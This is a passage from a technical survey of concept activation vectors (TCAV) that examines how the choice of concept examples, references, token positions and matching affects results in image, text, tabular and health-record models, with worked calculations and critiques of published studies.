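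For each result, they trained 200 CAVs, drawing up to 300 new concept examples and 300 new comparison windows each time. Their significance test therefore accounted for sampling noise from both the concept examples and the comparison windows, but did not separate the two.

Atrial fibrillation makes heartbeats uneven, so a CAV for uneven spacing could represent fibrillation instead. To check this, the researchers rebuilt all the CAVs using only windows without fibrillation. Six of the nine results kept their sign and significance. Uneven spacing at the final depth went from a significant negative effect to a significant positive one. Of the other two results, one lost significance and one gained it. Rebuilding the CAVs changed both the concept examples and the comparison windows, so the test can't show which change was responsible.

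Jennah and colleagues then trained four more copies of the network with different random seeds and repeated the analysis without fibrillation windows. They counted a result as replicated if it was significant and had the same sign in all five networks. They counted it as reversed if the original result was significant and at least one other network gave a significant result with the opposite sign. By their count, three results replicated, two were inconclusive and four reversed.

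One of the three replications, the distance to a rhythm change at the middle depth, does not meet the paper's own rule because it was not significant in the original network. Applying the rule strictly leaves two replications (both at the earliest depth), three inconclusive results and four reversals.

The rule for reversals is easier to meet than the rule for replication because it requires only one network with a conflicting result. But all four reversals would still count if the rule required two such networks, and two of the four would if it required three.

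This is a case study with one network design, one database and five training runs. Five matching results are limited evidence of stability. If a result had a given sign in only 55% of all possible training runs, it would still have that sign in all five runs about 5% of the time.

TCAV could be right about both networks even if its result reverses after retraining, because two equally accurate networks can use a concept differently. Jennah and colleagues had no independent measure of what each network used. Their result matters most to analysts who want to generalise from one network to others trained in the same way. It does not show that two analysts would disagree about the same network.

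### Several people defining one concept

Göpfert, Haig and colleagues studied words that people use differently, such as "funny" and "violent", in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained CAVs on the tags users gave to films and distinguished two kinds of disagreement. People may agree on what "violent" means but disagree on how much violence a film needs before the word applies, or they may mean different things by the same word.

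Differences in what people mean by a tag necessarily change what a CAV represents, but differences in how strictly they apply it may not. If a network represents violence along a single direction, a strict tagger's examples lie further along it than a lenient tagger's, but both give CAVs with the same direction. If one person tags films that show bloodshed as violent and another tags films that show cruelty, the CAVs may point in different directions. Göpfert and colleagues developed a method that assigns different senses of a tag to different users, which could also help analysts decide whether they are testing one concept or two.

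People also differ when they name what a network has learned. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), five people named the visual concepts in a bird classifier's activation maps, using photographs of 12 species. They recognised concepts in many of the images, with some differences between people. Because they were naming existing activations, the study did not test whether they would have collected similar concept examples.

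Borderline cases are a likely source of disagreement between analysts, even when they agree on the obvious examples of a concept. In interviews for *Agile Deliberation* (2025), professional content moderators said it was fairly easy to outline a new visual concept but hard to find pictures on its boundary. Looking for such pictures made them question their own intuitions.

For the two analysts, the most important change in the design is taking concept examples from another source while keeping the references and the network fixed. It is also the least tested. The comparison of ADE20k and Pascal changed the references too. Apart from work on brain recordings, there seems to be no published test in which several people define a concept separately and compare their TCAV conclusions. No one appears to have made all five changes on one task and measured how much each contributes to the variance.

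Such a test would need few pictures. Ten people could each collect two sets of 50 striped pictures without seeing any scores, then test the same network with the same reference pictures. The difference between the scores from one person's two sets would show how much the score varies when the definition stays the same. If scores differed much more between people, the cause would be how they understood "striped" or where they looked for pictures.

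## Defining concepts for text models

Examples of "positive opinion" for a text model might be adjectives, sentences or whole film reviews, whereas examples of "striped" for an image model would all be pictures. TCAV accepts all of these kinds of text. Li notes that the method has had relatively limited use on text, so there is less evidence than for images about which kind of example works best.

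A text model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a vector of activations for every token. Once the analyst reduces these to one vector per text, the CAV and the TCAV score work as they do for images.

### Words, sentences and documents

A word list is quick to build and quick for another analyst to check, but it leaves out context, which can reverse what a word conveys. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) gives the examples "Not too bad actually" and "He called me an idiot, but he was just joking". A CAV trained on "bad" and "idiot" as single words may not match what the model computes for them in those sentences.

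A sentence supplies context, but it also has a subject, a length and a style, and a document has more of each. Suppose an analyst uses five-star film reviews as concept examples and encyclopedia articles as references. If the effects on the activations add up, the difference of means is

$$v = d_{\text{opinion}} + d_{\text{topic}} + d_{\text{length}} + d_{\text{style}}.$$

Only the first term is the intended concept.

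Photographs have the same problem, as the water around boats showed, but an analyst can't remove the topic from a review the way they can grey out water. They can, however, easily change one word of a sentence and leave the rest exactly as it was, which is hard to do with the stripes on a shirt.

### Which tokens to use

BERT and RoBERTa, which researchers often adapt for classification, put a special marker at the start of every text. Classifiers built on them usually base their decision on the marker's activations. If the CAV is trained on these activations, each text supplies one vector, whatever its length.

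Models that generate text usually process it from left to right, so a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The activations at "was" are therefore the same in "The acting was superb" and "The acting was dreadful". To distinguish the two sentences, the analyst has to record the activations at the adjective or later.

Averaging over all the tokens avoids choosing a position, but it can dilute the concept. Suppose that the adjective shifts the activations at its own position by $\delta$, and that each position varies independently between texts with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging over $T$ tokens shrinks the shift to $\delta/T$ and the noise only to $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, so the ratio of the two is

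$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}.$$

For a 25-token sentence, this is a fifth of the ratio at the adjective. The real loss is probably smaller, because these models pass information between tokens.

The analyst must also decide where to take the step along the CAV. If $P$ is the set of chosen positions and $\nabla_t h$ is the gradient with respect to the activations of token $t$, the concept sensitivity is

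$$S(x) = \sum_{t \in P} \nabla_t h(x) \cdot v.$$

If the last token contributes $0.3$ and the others contribute $-0.5$ in total, a step at only the last token counts as positive and a step at all tokens at once counts as negative.

### What replaces the class output

A sentiment classifier has a logit for "positive review", but a model that writes text has one logit for each token it could write next. Measuring a concept's effect on the logit of a single word, such as "great", can mislead, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If a step along the CAV raises the logit of "great" by 0.5 and that of "terrible" by 0.8, the effect on "great" looks positive, although "great" has become less likely relative to "terrible".

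The difference between two logits avoids this:

$$m(x) = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-).$$

Here $y^+$ is the answer that fits the concept and $y^-$ is the one that does not. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses it to measure how a language model answers multiple-choice questions. For TCAV, the analyst would take the gradient of $m$ and compute the share of prompts for which $m$ increases in the direction of the CAV.

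For longer answers, the analyst can add up the token log probabilities in each of two complete responses and compare the totals. The responses should have similar lengths, because every extra token lowers the total. The prompts take the place of the class's inputs, so the score applies only to the kind of prompt the analyst tested.

### Positive adjectives and film reviews

For their text experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau hand-picked lists of positive, negative and neutral adjectives, extending a set of Captum tutorials. They used the IMDB film review dataset and two layers each of the BERT classifier and SmolLM2-1.7B. They were studying noise, so their results show how steady the scores are, but not whether the lists capture opinion.

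The table gives the standard deviation of a single TCAV score for the BERT classifier with 300 references, calculated from the fitted curves. The layer affected this deviation more than the method of training the CAV did.

| How they trained the CAV | BERT, encoder 2 | BERT, encoder 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Hinge loss | 0.07 | 0.19 |

If an analyst uses passages from reviews as references for lists of single adjectives like these, length becomes part of the concept. Using the neutral adjectives as references instead removes the difference in length, because both sets then consist of single words.

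Crabbé and van der Schaar defined the concept "positive adjective" with whole sentences. They trained a small convolutional network to tell positive IMDB reviews from negative ones. Their concept examples were 90 sentences containing positive adjectives, and their references were 90 random sentences from a dataset of poems, which they checked for positive adjectives. At the network's second-to-last layer, their concept activation region correctly classified 87% of 60 new sentences, half of which contained the concept. With so few sentences, the 95% confidence interval is about 76% to 93%.

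They concluded that the network encodes the concept, which they found consistent with the importance of positive adjectives in positive reviews. But unless the positive sentences also came from poems, the labels also separated poems from other text. Poems tend to have older vocabulary, unusual word order and different punctuation, and a classifier could reach 87% using these differences alone. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't rule this out if they came from the same sources.

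Two further sets of sentences could.

| New test sentences | Result if the classifier detects adjectives | Result if it detects genre |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of poetry with positive adjectives | Concept present | Concept absent |
| Ordinary sentences without positive adjectives | Concept absent | Concept present |

There is some reason to expect the first pattern, because the network learned only to judge reviews and its second-to-last layer may keep little information about whether a text is a poem. Even so, the test would show only that the layer encodes positive adjectives. Crabbé and van der Schaar did not measure how the network's output responds to them.

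### Sentence pairs that differ in one word

A safer set uses the same sentence several times and changes only the adjective.

| Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| The soundtrack was wonderful. | The soundtrack was orchestral. | The soundtrack was dreadful. |
| It is a brilliant film about chess. | It is a recent film about chess. | It is a terrible film about chess. |
| Her delightful second novel opens in Rome. | Her short second novel opens in Rome. | Her tedious second novel opens in Rome. |

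Pairing a positive sentence with its neutral version largely cancels topic, genre and sentence structure, as matched pairs of generated responses would. But choosing a neutral or a negative counterpart still changes what the CAV measures. Suppose that, relative to a neutral adjective, a positive one shifts the activations by $e + s$ and a negative one by $e - s$, where $e$ is the effect all opinionated adjectives share and $s$ is the effect that separates praise from criticism. The positive-neutral CAV is then $e + s$, and the positive-negative CAV is $2s$. If a step along $e$ changes the logit by $-0.3$ and a step along $s$ changes it by $+0.2$, the first CAV changes it by $-0.1$ and the second by $+0.4$. An analyst who wants to know whether praise matters more than criticism needs the positive-negative contrast.

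Ten adjectives in ten sentence frames make 100 pairs, but a classifier can learn to recognise just those ten words, so the held-out pairs should use new adjectives in new frames. The adjectives in a pair should also be about equally common and split into the same number of tokens. The analyst also has to decide whether the concept is positive adjectives or positive opinions, because "The soundtrack was not wonderful" contains a positive adjective but expresses a negative opinion.

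### One kind of abuse from two datasets

In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) asked why classifiers trained before the COVID-19 pandemic missed much of the anti-Asian abuse that came with it. They labelled an abusive tweet explicit if it contained profanity, insults or rudeness that a reader could recognise without knowing about the pandemic. They labelled the rest implicit, including tweets that blamed China by renaming the virus.

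They defined each of six concepts with 100 tweets and took the activations from RoBERTa's opening marker. They built the implicit concept twice, once from the East-Asian Prejudice dataset (EA) and once from COVID-HATE (CH), to see whether the source affected the result. The table shows the average TCAV scores for the abusive class in three of their classifiers.

| Training data of the classifier | Explicit anti-Asian abuse | Implicit abuse, from EA | Implicit abuse, from CH | Generic hate |
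|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Tweets from before the pandemic | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| EA tweets from the pandemic | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

Although the same people labelled both datasets by the same rule, the scores for the Wikipedia classifier still differed by 0.32. The researchers' conclusion did not change, because they found neither implicit score significantly different from a random concept's score in the two older classifiers. The lack of significance is surprising for the 0.32, which is an average over 1,000 CAVs with a standard deviation of 0.44. Its standard error would be only about 0.014 if the CAVs were independent.

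The pattern across concepts is consistent with the classifiers' performance. The Wikipedia classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.69 on the mostly explicit CH tweets and 0.27 on the mostly implicit EA tweets.

The zeros in the table need care because of how the researchers computed the CAVs. When they trained linear classifiers against random tweets, the choice of random tweets affected the results so much that they could not reproduce them. They switched to averaging the activations of five concept examples at a time, without subtracting a reference mean. The concept sensitivity then has two parts:

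$$\nabla h \cdot \mu_C = \nabla h \cdot \mu_R + \nabla h \cdot (\mu_C - \mu_R).$$

The first part is the same for every concept. Suppose it is $-1.0$ for some tweet. Explicit abuse with a second part of $1.4$ then has a sensitivity of $0.4$, while implicit abuse with a second part of $0.8$ has a sensitivity of $-0.2$. The implicit examples count as negative, although they raise the logit relative to ordinary tweets. A concept made of random tweets has a second part near zero, so it would score 0 instead of the usual 0.5. They found a score of 0 in every classifier.

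A score of 0 in this study therefore does not show that a classifier ignores implicit abuse. Comparing explicit and implicit abuse is sounder because both contain the same first part.

Nejadgholi and colleagues also used this dependence on examples to estimate how implicit a tweet was. They averaged two explicit tweets with the new one and measured how far the TCAV score fell. They then added the 3,000 EA tweets with the lowest scores to the Wikipedia classifier's training data. The classifier's AUC on the EA test tweets rose from 0.64 to 0.81, compared with 0.72 when they added the whole EA training set. One tweet in three could evidently change a CAV enough to be informative, so a concept defined with a handful of texts may depend heavily on each one.

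### Templates filled from a word list

A template puts words from a list into a fixed context. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) filled the template "[group] are [emotion word]" with seven protected groups, such as women and immigrants, and 368 words for anger and disgust. They were testing whether three RoBERTa classifiers treated negative emotion as enough to make a text abusive. A sentence such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting" contains the concept without being hateful.

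This time they did train linear classifiers, each on 50 concept examples and 200 random tweets. They reported the usual TCAV score and a magnitude, which adds up the positive concept sensitivities and divides by the number of inputs. As an independent check, they used 140 hateful and 140 non-hateful sentences that all contained the concept. They measured each classifier's accuracy at every decision threshold and subtracted the area under that curve from 1. For equally large sets, this works out as

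$$\frac{1 - (\bar{p}_{\text{hateful}} - \bar{p}_{\text{non-hateful}})}{2},$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability of abuse that the classifier assigns. A result of 0.5 means that it gives both sets the same average.

| Classifier | TCAV score (random concept) | Magnitude (random concept) | Over-reliance in the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.67 (0.5) | 0.05 (0.00) | 0.41 |
| Jigsaw | 1.00 (0.7) | 0.04 (0.05) | 0.40 |
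| TweetEval | 1.00 (0.7) | 0.15 (0.01) | 0.50 |

The TCAV score did not distinguish Jigsaw from TweetEval, but the magnitude did. Both the magnitude and the check showed that TweetEval relied most on the concept. TweetEval gave hateful and non-hateful sentences the same average probability, while the averages for Jigsaw differed by 0.20.

The template mentions protected groups, so the CAV could reflect the groups as well as the emotion. This is a concern because Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, found that a toxic-language classifier had learned the concept of sentiment as expected for some classes, but that words naming identity groups outweighed it. In the 2023 study, the researchers repeated their test with the template "They are [emotion word]" and a separate concept for each of four emotions. TweetEval's magnitude was 0.20 for disgust and 0.17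 for anger, no lower than when the template named groups, so the identity terms probably do not explain its earlier result.

For this second test, they wrote new check sentences for each emotion, 40 abusive and 40 non-abusive. Each cell below shows the magnitude, then the over-reliance in the check.

| Classifier | Disgust | Anger | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.02 / 0.35 | 0.02 / 0.19 | 0.01 / 0.25 |
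| Jigsaw | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.03 / 0.14 | 0.05 / 0.22 |
| TweetEval | 0.20 / 0.36 | 0.17 / 0.36 | 0.11 / 0.35 | 0.13 / 0.35 |

The two measures agree about TweetEval but rank the other two classifiers in opposite orders for all four emotions, although Nejadgholi and colleagues describe the measures as agreeing. For anger, Civil Comments relied on the concept almost as much as TweetEval in the check, but its magnitude was about an eighth of TweetEval's. Agreement on the worst of three classifiers is modest support for the method. The researchers advise using the magnitude only to compare classifiers, not as an absolute score.

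The template also introduces a confound, because every concept example is a short statement about a group of people, while the references are ordinary tweets. The random concepts also consist of ordinary tweets, so the significance test does not control for the template. Sentences such as "They are [neutral word]" would make better references. The template has less effect on differences between the emotions because all four concepts use it. For example, TweetEval's higher magnitude for disgust than for sadness is unlikely to come from sentence structure.

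### How the prompt changes the direction

Research on steering vectors tests more directly how wording affects a concept direction. Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a language model's activations to change what it writes. Braun and colleagues computed theirs as a difference of means over matched pairs, so these vectors are effectively CAVs.

They used Llama2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. In the simplest format, the two texts in a pair contain the same question and differ only in the answer at the end, where the researchers recorded the activations. They also tried putting an instruction before the question, adding five worked examples, or leaving out the answer so that the instruction or examples created the contrast. Combining these options gave seven formats.

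Vectors computed from 5 to 30 pairs varied widely, but with 200 to 500 pairs in one format, vectors from different samples had a cosine similarity above 0.99. When the researchers kept the questions and changed the format, the similarity ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. With 200 to 500 pairs, almost none of this difference can be sampling noise. Some of it may come from the token position, since the formats without an answer use the last token of the prompt instead.

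All seven formats nevertheless changed the model's answers by similar amounts on average. Two vectors can have similar effects even if they point in very different directions. Suppose they are $u + w_1$ and $u + w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ have equal length and are at right angles to $u$ and to each other. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are about 3.6 times as long as $u$, the cosine similarity is only 0.07, but both vectors have the same effect if the output depends only on the component along $u$. A low similarity between two text CAVs therefore does not prove that their TCAV scores would differ, and Braun and colleagues did not compute TCAV scores.

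The averages also hide cases where the vector moved the answer in the wrong direction. This happened for about a third of the test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. The vector worked better on datasets where the differences within pairs pointed the same way, and on those where the two sets of activations overlapped less along the vector.

An analyst can use the first of these as a check on a set of matched texts by computing the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the CAV. The result needs a baseline, because every pair contributes to the CAV. If all $n$ differences have length 1 and the average similarity between two of them is $\rho$, their average similarity to the CAV is

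$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

A set of 25 unrelated pairs ($\rho = 0$) gives a value of 0.20, and a set of 250 gives 0.06. A value of 0.25 would therefore be encouraging with 250 pairs but close to meaningless with 25.

Braun attributes the failures to behaviours that a single direction cannot represent well. The pairs might also disagree because a dataset's questions cover different topics. A set labelled "honesty" could mix questions about facts with questions about promises, and a model that represented each kind along a separate direction would show the same low agreement. The evidence comes from one model and from correlations across datasets, which aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

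Whether vectors transfer to new prompts is uncertain for the same reason. Braun and colleagues tested every vector on one plain format, and vectors from the other formats transferred to it on average. But Braun's thesis cites work by Tan and colleagues in which steering vectors worked less well when the prompt changed. Analysts who want to draw general conclusions about a model should compute the TCAV score with at least two formats.

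### Changing the output and using a concept

Successful steering does not show that a model uses a concept, and an analyst can confuse several different tests.

| What the analyst does | What a clear effect shows |
|---|---|
| Trains a classifier on the activations | The layer distinguishes the two sets of texts |
| Computes the gradient along the CAV, as in TCAV | A very small step would change the output for these inputs |
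| Adds the vector while the model runs | A step of that size changes the output |
| Removes the direction and runs the model again | The output depended on something along that direction |

The second and third tests can give conflicting results. Suppose adding $\lambda v$ changes the output by $0.1\lambda - 0.3\lambda^2$. The gradient at $\lambda = 0$ is $0.1$, which TCAV counts as positive, but adding the full vector ($\lambda = 1$) changes the output by $-0.2$. A large step can also produce activations that no ordinary text would, and the model's response to those is weak evidence of how it normally works.

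Steering can even succeed when the vector doesn't represent the concept. In the format with answers, part of each difference comes from the answer token. If "Yes" is the matching answer for 80% of the questions and "No" for the rest, the vector contains $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ of the difference between "Yes" and "No". Adding it would make the model output "Yes" more often, whatever the question was about. Balancing the answers, so that "Yes" and "No" each match half of the questions, removes this part.

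Nejadgholi and colleagues describe amnesic probing, which removes a feature and checks whether the predictions change. This comes closest to testing whether the model uses the feature, but it also depends on the concept examples. If the direction learned from them also encodes genre, removing that direction removes genre information too.

### What to document

Another analyst can rebuild and judge a text concept set only if its author records the following:

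- The texts themselves, who wrote them and where they came from, with the rule for including a text. The rule should cover negated, quoted and joking uses.
- The reference texts, which properties the analyst matched (topic, genre, length, template, authorship) and which still differ.
- The number of separate words, sentence frames and sources, as well as the number of texts.
- The exact prompt around each text, the layer, the tokens whose activations form the vector, and the tokens where the step applies.
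- The method of computing the CAV, whether it subtracts the references, and the score that random texts receive under the same method.
- The output, including the exact answer tokens or responses for a model that writes text, and the inputs or prompts tested.
- The held-out accuracy on new words in new sentences, and on texts from a source that supplied neither set.
- The TCAV score from a second concept set with different wording, next to the score from the first.

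## Defining concepts for tables and health records

An analyst can define "female" in a table of census records by selecting every row whose sex column contains that value. Another analyst with the same file would get the same rows, which is rarely true of striped pictures or positive reviews. But those rows also differ from the rest of the table in age, occupation and marital status, and the CAV reflects these differences too.

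TCAV may be unnecessary when the concept is already a column in the table. If sex is one of the model's inputs, the analyst can change that value in a row, leave the other columns alone and see how the prediction changes. This doesn't work for a concept like "striped" in a photograph, which has no single entry to edit. TCAV also needs activations and gradients, so it doesn't apply directly to ensembles of decision trees, which are still common for tables.

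Other concepts combine columns or depend on a threshold, and the choice of threshold can reverse the result. Suppose one activation in an income model is 1 for people aged 40 to 65 and 0 for everyone else. In the table, 50% of people are under 40, 40% are between 40 and 65, and 10% are over 65. If "older" means over 40, this activation averages 0.8 in the concept examples and 0 in the other rows, so the difference of means is +0.8. If "older" means over 65, the averages are 0 and 0.44, and the difference is −0.44.

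### Sex in the Adult income data

Wenkmann and Garreau trained a model on UCI Adult, a standard set of US census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They took two concepts, "male" and "female", from the sex column and used random rows from the same table as references.

These two concepts amount to a single test. If a share $p$ of the rows are women, the mean of random references is $\mu_R = p\,\mu_F + (1-p)\,\mu_M$, and the expected differences of means are

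$$\mu_F - \mu_R = (1-p)(\mu_F - \mu_M), \qquad \mu_M - \mu_R = -p\,(\mu_F - \mu_M).$$

The "male" and "female" CAVs point in exactly opposite directions, so their TCAV scores add up to 1, apart from noise and inputs with zero sensitivity. A high score for "male" therefore does not independently confirm a low score for "female". If a third of the rows are women, roughly the share in Adult, the "male" CAV is also half as long as the "female" one. The same noise in the references then changes its direction more, which may be why the "male" CAVs varied more than the "female" ones in Wenkmann and Garreau's results.

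The other columns enter through the difference $\mu_F - \mu_M$. Suppose that each attribute shifts the activations by a fixed amount and that the shifts add up. Then

$$\mu_F - \mu_M = s + \sum_j (q_{j,F} - q_{j,M})\,d_j,$$

where $s$ is the shift from the sex column itself, $d_j$ is the shift from attribute $j$, such as being married or doing clerical work, and $q_{j,F}$ and $q_{j,M}$ are the shares of women and men with that attribute. If 15% of the women and 60% of the men are married, the CAV contains $-0.45$ times the shift for "married".

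Now suppose that a step along $s$ changes the logit for a high income by $+0.1$ and a step along "married" changes it by $+0.8$. The sensitivity to "female" is

$$0.1 - 0.45 \times 0.8 = -0.26.$$

TCAV would count this as negative, although the network slightly favours women over men with the same marital status. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) likewise describes a set of photographs for "man" as a bag of concepts that can include white shirts and offices.

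### What matching changes

The analyst can pair each woman with a man of the same marital status. The difference in marital status then cancels out, and the sensitivity in the example becomes $+0.1$. The unmatched CAV shows what happens when a record becomes more like a typical woman's record in this table, which is what a bank needs if it wants to know whether its model disadvantages women overall. The matched CAV shows what happens when sex changes and marital status does not, which is closer to what a programmer needs to find out whether the model uses the sex column.

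Whether to match on occupation is harder to decide. If women in the data earn less partly because employers keep them out of well-paid jobs, matching on occupation leaves that effect out of the concept. An analyst who suspects this kind of discrimination should not match on occupation, or should report the score with and without matching on it.

Matching also changes which people the CAV describes. Because most of the women in the example are unmarried, most of the matched men are too, and the CAV mainly contrasts unmarried women with unmarried men. Adult also has a column for family role, whose values include "Husband" and "Wife", so exact matching on that column would exclude almost every married person.

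Editing the column directly removes the need for matched people. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes a general version, the causal concept effect, which changes the concept by intervention. But if the family column still contains "Wife" after the edit, the row describes a kind of person who hardly ever appears in the model's training data.

### Concepts as rules over columns

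*Concept-Based Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pendyala and Choi, 2022) defines a concept as a rule that is true or false for each row, such as "age < 25" or "education = Doctorate". Rows that satisfy the rule are the concept examples, and the other rows are the references. The later *TabCBM*, which proposes networks that learn their own concepts from tables, describes its own definition of a tabular concept as the first.

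In a course project, Pendyala and Choi tested their approach on TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. Their score averages the concept sensitivities, so it can be negative, whereas the usual TCAV score counts the positive ones.

They began with a synthetic table of a million training rows. A row belongs to class 1 if its first two columns have opposite signs and to class 0 if they have the same sign, so neither column alone predicts the class. The concepts "first positive, second negative" and "first negative, second positive" had positive scores for class 1 and negative scores for class 0, while the two same-sign concepts had the reverse. For two concepts defined by rules about irrelevant columns, the linear classifiers did no better than guessing, and the significance test removed the resulting CAVs.

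The results match the design, but they don't show that the CAVs represent the rules. Every row that satisfies "first positive, second negative" belongs to class 1. If the four sign combinations are equally common, a third of the other rows do too. A CAV that represented only "class 1" would give the same scores. A stricter test would contrast the two opposite-sign combinations with each other, since both belong to class 1.

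The Adult experiment has a similar weakness. Pendyala and Choi tested five concepts: being under 25, coming from Mexico, being female, coming from India and having a doctorate. In the training data, the share of people with low incomes was highest for the under-25s and fell in that order. The TCAV scores followed the same order, which Pendyala and Choi take as evidence that TCAV reveals biases in the data. But most people under 25 in the data have low incomes, so a CAV that represented low income would also produce this order. The order shows that the scores reflect associations in the table, but not that the network uses age or country of birth.

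### Generated rows

Rare concepts may have too few rows, so Pendyala and Choi also trained CTGAN, a model that generates realistic table rows, on the available data and sorted the generated rows by the rule. CAVs from these rows ranked the five concepts in the same order as CAVs from real rows. However, generated rows can't add information about a group that was rare in the training data. If the original table has 100 people from India, 10,000 generated ones still depend on those 100, and the noise between repeated draws will look smaller than it is.

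The researchers also tried drawing each column's values independently and uniformly from its range. On Adult, the accuracy of the resulting classifiers varied so much that they considered the CAVs unreliable. On the synthetic table, whose columns are already independent, the same procedure hardly changed the results.

Generating each column independently removes the correlation between sex and marriage but produces unfamiliar inputs, such as 17-year-old widows with doctorates. Uniform sampling also makes extreme values far too common. Shuffling each column separately would keep its original distribution and change only the combinations, which would help show whether the unfamiliar combinations or the extreme values made the CAVs unreliable.

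### A fairness measure from concept sensitivity

Pendyala and Choi call a model fair with respect to sex if it is equally sensitive to "female" and "male" for every class. They also define a version based on the average angle between the gradient and the CAV, where 90 degrees means fair. They suggest that this can reveal which layers contribute to a biased prediction, unlike comparing the predictions alone.

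To test the idea, they trained several TabNets on versions of Adult with different gaps between the sexes. They compared the TCAV results with demographic parity, which requires the model to predict high incomes equally often for women and men. When a network predicted high incomes more often for men, the sensitivity was negative for "female" and positive for "male". Both sensitivities moved towards zero as the gap in predictions closed.

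Some of this agreement is built in. If the part of the network above the chosen layer is linear, with weights $w$, and the CAV is the difference of means between women and men, then

$$w \cdot (\mu_F - \mu_M) = \text{mean logit for women} - \text{mean logit for men}.$$

The concept sensitivity is then the difference in average logits, which the analyst could calculate without a CAV. Pendyala and Choi trained linear classifiers, and TabNet has more layers above the ones they tested, so this equality holds only approximately in their experiment.

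Averaging also lets a biased model pass. If the angle is 60 degrees for half of the inputs and 120 degrees for the other half, the average is 90 degrees, which counts as fair even though the network responds to sex for every input.

### Cancer grades computed from two columns

Crabbé and van der Schaar used an established medical rule to define their concepts. They trained a network on the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it. The inputs were age, a blood test, the stage of the tumour and two Gleason scores, which describe how abnormal the tumour's two most common cell patterns look. Doctors combine these scores into a grade from 1 to 5. The grade was not an input, and the researchers tested whether the network had learned it.

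For each grade, Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a linear classifier on the network's second-to-last-layer activations for 250 patients with the grade and 250 without it. Accuracy on 100 new patients ranged from 90% to 100%. Higher grades were more strongly associated with death, and the Gleason scores were the most important inputs for telling the grades apart. The researchers concluded that the network had implicitly identified the grades.

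The accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the raw Gleason scores almost give the grades directly. In the standard system, a total of 6 or less is grade 1 and a total of 9 or 10 is grade 5, so one threshold on the total separates each of them from the rest. Grade 2 is 3+4 and grade 3 is 4+3, and a straight boundary on the two scores can isolate either one, apart from rare combinations such as 3+5. Grade 4, a total of 8, is the only grade that a straight boundary can't isolate, because its scores lie between those of other grades. Even for grade 4, a rule that accepts every total of 8 or more would be at least 90% accurate if no more than a fifth of the comparison patients had grade 5.

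A classifier trained on the raw inputs would show how much the network adds. The association with death also needs checking, because when the classifiers are this accurate, the TCAR score mostly reflects how common each grade is among men who died. A more direct test would compare the network's predictions for patients with 3+4 and 4+3, matched on age, blood test and stage. Both scores total 7, so a consistent difference in predictions would show that the network distinguishes the two grades.

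### Concepts that unfold over time

In health records, whether a concept applies can also change over time. A patient may have an infection for only part of a hospital stay, and no single column marks when it begins. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) extended TCAV to recurrent networks, which process a record one time step at a time and update their activations at each step.

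They define a concept by a time window in a patient's record, such as the 24 hours before a kidney injury. The references are windows from control patients in whom the concept does not occur. The researchers tried three ways of turning these windows into a CAV:

- They trained the classifier on the activations at the end of each window, assuming that the end point represents the whole course of events.
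- They used the activations at every step of the window as separate examples.
- They subtracted the activations at the start of the window from those at the end, so that the CAV describes a change.

They then measured two quantities at every step of a new record. The first is the alignment, which shows whether the patient's activations have recently moved in the direction of the concept:

$$A_t = \frac{(a_t - a_{t-\Delta}) \cdot v}{\|a_t - a_{t-\Delta}\|},$$

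where $a_t$ is the activation vector at time $t$, $v$ is the CAV with length 1, and $\Delta$ is a fixed lag, such as 24 hours. The second is the ordinary concept sensitivity at that moment, $\nabla h(a_t) \cdot v$.

Both measures respond best to transitions. If an infection has lasted longer than the lag, the activations may no longer be moving towards the infection concept. Mincu and colleagues also took the gradient of the predicted probability $p$ rather than the logit, which multiplies the sensitivity by $p(1-p)$. That factor is 0.25 at a risk of 50% and about 0.02 at 98%, so the same effect on the logit gives a sensitivity about 13 times smaller at the higher risk. The sign stays the same, but the averages they report depend on magnitudes and so are affected.

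### A synthetic record with known causes

To check the method, the researchers generated 10,000 time series with 100 steps and ten features each. They used two independent concepts, each with its own label and five of the features. When a concept began, a regular wave appeared in its features and its label switched on. The researchers trained a three-layer recurrent network to predict both labels, and it reached 95% accuracy. The table gives results for the first concept as ranges over the three layers.

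| How they built the CAV | Accuracy on held-out examples | Accuracy at all steps of new series |
|---|---|---|
| End of the window | 94–95% | 85–93% |
| Every step of the window | 89–92% | 88–91% |
| End minus start | 71–76% | 81–83% |

Three of the six CAVs built from changes (two concepts at three layers) were no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. The alignment was negative before the concept began and rose sharply when it did. For the second label, only the second concept had sensitivities clearly different from zero, as expected from the causal graph.

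This shows that the method can find the right cause when the concepts are independent and share no features. Neither condition holds in a hospital, where infections, drugs and kidney problems often occur together. The researchers' code can also generate concepts that affect the same features, which would be a more realistic test.

### Predicting kidney injury

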